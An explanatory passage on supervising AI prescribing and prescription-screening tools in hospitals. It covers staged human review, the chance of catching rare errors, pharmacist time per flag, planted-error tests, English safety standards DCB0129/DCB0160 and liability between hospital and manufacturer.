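Human review can also be strict at first and loosen as evidence about the tool builds up. Britain's commission recommended a staged approach to authorising new AI models. The MHRA compares it to the L-plates of learner drivers, because a new model would work under close supervision until it had shown that it was safe in real use. As a hypothetical example, take an AI that prescribes acne creams from a short list, with three stages of oversight:

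- **First 100 patients:** a physician approves every prescription before the patient gets it.
- **Up to the 500th patient:** a physician reviews the decisions afterwards.
- **After that:** a physician checks a sample each week.

Only the first stage can stop a wrong prescription before it reaches the patient, though the later reviews can reveal a pattern of mistakes and limit further harm. Relying on later reviews is sensible for acne creams, where most mistakes would cause irritation or delay, but a poor choice for chemotherapy, where a single wrong dose can kill.

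The number of patients also limits what the physicians can learn. The table shows the chance that they will see at least one serious mistake, assuming one prescription per patient and a reviewer who recognises every mistake.

| How often the AI makes a serious mistake | Chance of seeing one in the first 100 patients | Chance of seeing one in the first 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 99% | Almost 100% |
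| 1 in 100 | 63% | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 39% |

The first stage would almost certainly expose a bad system, but it could easily miss a mistake that affects one patient in 1,000. A physician who sees the AI's choice before forming an opinion may also approve some wrong prescriptions, which would make both problems less likely to be detected.

A hospital could use similar stages for a screening tool that clears prescriptions without a pharmacist. Pharmacists would first screen every prescription without seeing the tool's result, then review prescriptions after the tool has cleared them, and finally check only a random sample. The hospital in Shanghai had no such independent check on unflagged prescriptions when its software was passing double doses of the children's nasal spray. A hospital should probably return to the first stage after a software update or a change in the patients it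 serves, because the earlier results may no longer apply.

### Questions to answer before and after deployment

A policy that "a pharmacist will review the AI's advice" is hard to check, but a hospital can measure or look up the answers to the following questions.

| Question | Where to find the answer | Sign of a problem |
|---|---|---|
| How much time does a pharmacist have for each flag? | Staff rota and number of flags | Less time than a proper check takes |
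| How often do pharmacists open explanations? | Software log | They rarely open them, even for dangerous drugs |
| How much wrong advice do they catch? | Test cases with planted errors | They catch no more with explanations than without |
| Who is liable if they had no time? | Contract and hospital policy | Nobody, or only the pharmacist |

The time for each flag is whatever remains after the ordinary checks:

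time per flag = (screening time − time spent on unflagged prescriptions) ÷ number of flags

Suppose a ward pharmacist has 162 minutes to screen 240 prescriptions, and the tool flags 45 of them. If each of the 195 unflagged prescriptions takes 40 seconds, they take 130 minutes in total. The remaining 32 minutes allow 43 seconds for each flag, which isn't enough to read a short explanation and spend two minutes in the patient's record. The hospital could add staff, reduce false flags, or stop claiming that a pharmacist checks every flag. In Shanghai, the software set the review time at 30 seconds.

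If pharmacists have to click to see an explanation, the hospital can easily count how often they do. A low rate isn't necessarily bad, so comparing rates between drugs, or between the first month and the sixth, is more informative. Managers should not make the rate a target, since pharmacists could meet it by clicking without reading. If explanations are always on the screen, there are no clicks to count, so the hospital would have to rely on the planted tests.

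**Planted errors** measure what explanations are supposed to achieve. The hospital creates prescriptions for invented patients, gives some of them wrong advice, and mixes them with ordinary work. It needs three kinds of case:

- a wrong flag on a safe prescription
- a dangerous prescription with no flag
- a correct flag, to check that pharmacists aren't simply rejecting everything

The pharmacy has to make sure that nobody can dispense these prescriptions, and staff should know that the tests take place. Team results are less threatening than individual scores, and more reliable. If pharmacists catch half of 20 planted errors, the margin of error is about 22 percentage points. With 100 planted errors, or four for each of 25 pharmacists, it falls to about ten.

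To find out whether explanations help, the hospital can hide them in a random half of the planted cases. It would need about 170 cases of wrong advice in each half to have a good chance of detecting an increase from 50% to 65% in the share that pharmacists catch. That is a lot for one hospital, but several hospitals with the same tool could combine their results, and the manufacturer could pay for the test.

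In England, the DCB0129 standard requires manufacturers of health software to have a clinical safety framework, and DCB0160 puts equivalent duties on the organisations that use the software, according to Pharmacy Business' *AI in pharmacy*. A hospital could include the time per flag and the test results in its own safety assessment under DCB0160, and update them when staffing changes.

The hospital and the manufacturer need to settle liability in writing before anyone is harmed. Their contract could make the manufacturer responsible for software errors and the hospital responsible for providing the agreed review time. A patient could still sue the pharmacist, but the contract would make it easier to decide who pays.

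The software log could become evidence in such a case. On its own, a record that the pharmacist never opened the explanation makes the pharmacist look careless. The hospital should therefore also keep the rota and the number of flags for that shift, which might show that the pharmacist had 43 seconds for a check that takes more than two minutes.
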